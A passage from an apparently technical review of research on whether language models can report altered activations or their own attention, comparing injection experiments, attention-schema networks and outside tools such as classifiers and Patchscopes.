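Before the model had any training, the classifier identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still no better than chance. A transformer therefore spreads traces of a changed sentence to later positions without having learned to do so, and learns to use them in its answers much later.

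Attention carries these traces to later positions. When Rubin and colleagues blocked all attention from later positions to the altered sentence, the change disappeared completely from those positions. The alteration therefore leaves a mark on the sentence that later tokens can detect through attention.

Changing attention weights leaves no such mark, because raising one head's attention to S4 doesn't alter the vectors at S4's own tokens. A model could be excellent at finding sentences whose vectors were altered and still fail to report which sentence received extra attention.

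### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments in which researchers altered activations and asked whether or where something had changed.

| Study | What the researchers altered | What the model reported | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara, two 7B models | Activations in layer 16 | Whether anything changed | 0.5007 AUROC | 0.5 |
| Ferrara, fine-tuned Qwen | The first three tokens, in layer 16 | Whether anything changed | about 1.0 AUROC | 0.5 |
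| *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* | One of ten tokens | Which token, or none | 44–66% | 10% |
| Rubin and colleagues, layer 0 | One of nine sentences | Which sentence | 89.6% | 11.1% |
| Rubin and colleagues, layer 6 | One of nine sentences | Which sentence | 37.7% | 11.1% |

Model size is unlikely to be the main reason for the differences. Llama-3.1-8B located altered tokens 44% of the time, yet it was one of the eight models that showed no ability to detect changes in Ferrara's tests. This contrast is a little uncertain because Ferrara had few usable pairs for Llama. But Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than either of Ferrara's two main models, located altered tokens even more often than Llama did.

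The answer format probably explains part of the difference. A model that almost always answers "no change" scores 0.5 even if it has relevant information. Rubin and colleagues' prompt doesn't allow that answer, so even a weak preference for the right sentence counts. The ten-token task does allow "none", which makes its results more impressive.

The results also depend on the kind of change. The ten-token study used concept vectors chosen because the models responded to them, while Ferrara didn't select changes that were easy to report. Some concepts were also much easier to locate than others. In the gate heads, the changes for the easier concepts were only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger, but they matched the heads' query vectors 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. Whether a model reports a change may therefore depend largely on whether its existing heads happen to respond to it.

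Random vectors gave conflicting results. They didn't work in the ten-token task, but Rubin and colleagues' model located sentences altered with random vectors 32.6% of the time at layer 6, compared with 42.8% for concept vectors. Their method changes every word of a sentence instead of one token, so it leaves more traces. It also makes the model choose between sentences, so even a faint signal may lead to a correct answer.

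Training made the largest difference. Ferrara's fine-tuned model made no errors on a task where the original was at chance, and OLMo's accuracy rose from chance to 89.6% during training that included nothing specific to introspection. So an ordinary model's failure is weak evidence that its architecture can't support self-reports. But a success after fine-tuning may apply only to the kind of change used in the training examples.

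In all these experiments, researchers tell the model that someone may have altered it, and in most they make changes that would never occur in normal use. When a person asks which sentence a model relied on, nothing unusual has happened inside the model, so detecting anomalies won't help it answer.

### Networks that learn to predict their own attention

*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* studies attention more directly. The researchers trained small transformers to classify pictures of objects such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some of the networks had an extra module that learned to predict the network's own final attention pattern, and this prediction made up 5% of the training objective. The extra task had no significant effect on how well the networks classified pictures.

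The researchers then tested whether such training helps networks recognise each other's attention. They recorded attention patterns from one network, scrambled half of them, and trained another network to tell the real patterns from the scrambled ones. The table gives the judging network's average accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Source of the attention patterns | Judge that had learned to predict its own attention | Ordinary judge |
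|---|---|---|
| Network that had learned to predict its own attention | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Ordinary network | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Both kinds of training helped, but which network the patterns came from mattered more. The researchers suggest that learning to predict its own attention makes a network's attention simpler and more regular. However, the extra module also sets some attention weights to zero, and the recorded patterns include these zeros. Patterns with many zeros may be easier to tell from scrambled ones, so part of the improvement could come from the zeros.

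In a second task, pairs of networks took turns colouring a picture and lost points when they coloured the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks predicted their own attention earned an average reward of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91 and ordinary pairs 1.76. This result agrees with the theory that modelling one's own attention helps with cooperation, but the rewards don't measure whether the predictions are accurate.

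For self-reports, the design matters more than these scores because it shows that researchers can make a network's attention a training target without harming its main task. But the prediction is an array of numbers from a purpose-built module that receives the attended image as input. An ordinary language model has no such module and would have to express the result in words. The networks are also tiny compared with a language model.

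Normandale and colleagues propose a test based on similar ideas. Researchers would look inside a large model for a variable that represents the model's own attention, alter it, and check whether the model's priorities and reports both change as predicted. The group describes this as a test for consciousness but doesn't claim that modelling attention is enough for subjective experience.

The proposal has the same weakness as the injection experiments when used to test self-reports. Altering the variable could change the report directly, even if the variable never represented attention accurately. Researchers would also need to alter the attention weights and check whether the variable changes with them.

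### Reading the activations from outside

In experiments by Ferrara and by Rubin and colleagues, a simple classifier that used the model's activations did better than the model's own answers, often by a wide margin. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because Rubin and colleagues trained each one on 288 labelled trials but gave the model no examples.

Such classifiers also detect only what they were trained to detect, and sometimes only in one kind of text. In untrained networks, Rubin and colleagues' classifiers identified the altered sentence in new numbered lists 21 to 29% of the time. When the researchers removed the numbering from the same lists, accuracy fell to 11 or 12%, about chance. The networks may still have contained the information even though the classifiers could no longer detect it.

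Other tools translate activations into ordinary language. Patchscopes, a framework from 2024, copies a vector from one run of a model into a second run whose prompt gets the model to describe the vector's content. This is more flexible than a classifier with a fixed set of answers. It also differs from a self-report because the researcher chooses which vector to translate, and the model can't answer "no change" instead of describing it.

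But a translation is still generated text, and a fluent one can be wrong. For example, a translation that mentions the bridge and the year 1987 might reflect only the topic of the text. Nobody seems to have measured how reliably such tools recover attention weights, so for this purpose a translation needs the same checks as a self-report.

A translator that reads only a head's output also can't recover how the head split its attention between S2 and S3 if both have the same value vector. But someone who can extract that output can usually extract the query and key vectors too, and compute the attention weights exactly. Translation tools are therefore more useful for finding out what information a head passed on than for measuring where it attended.
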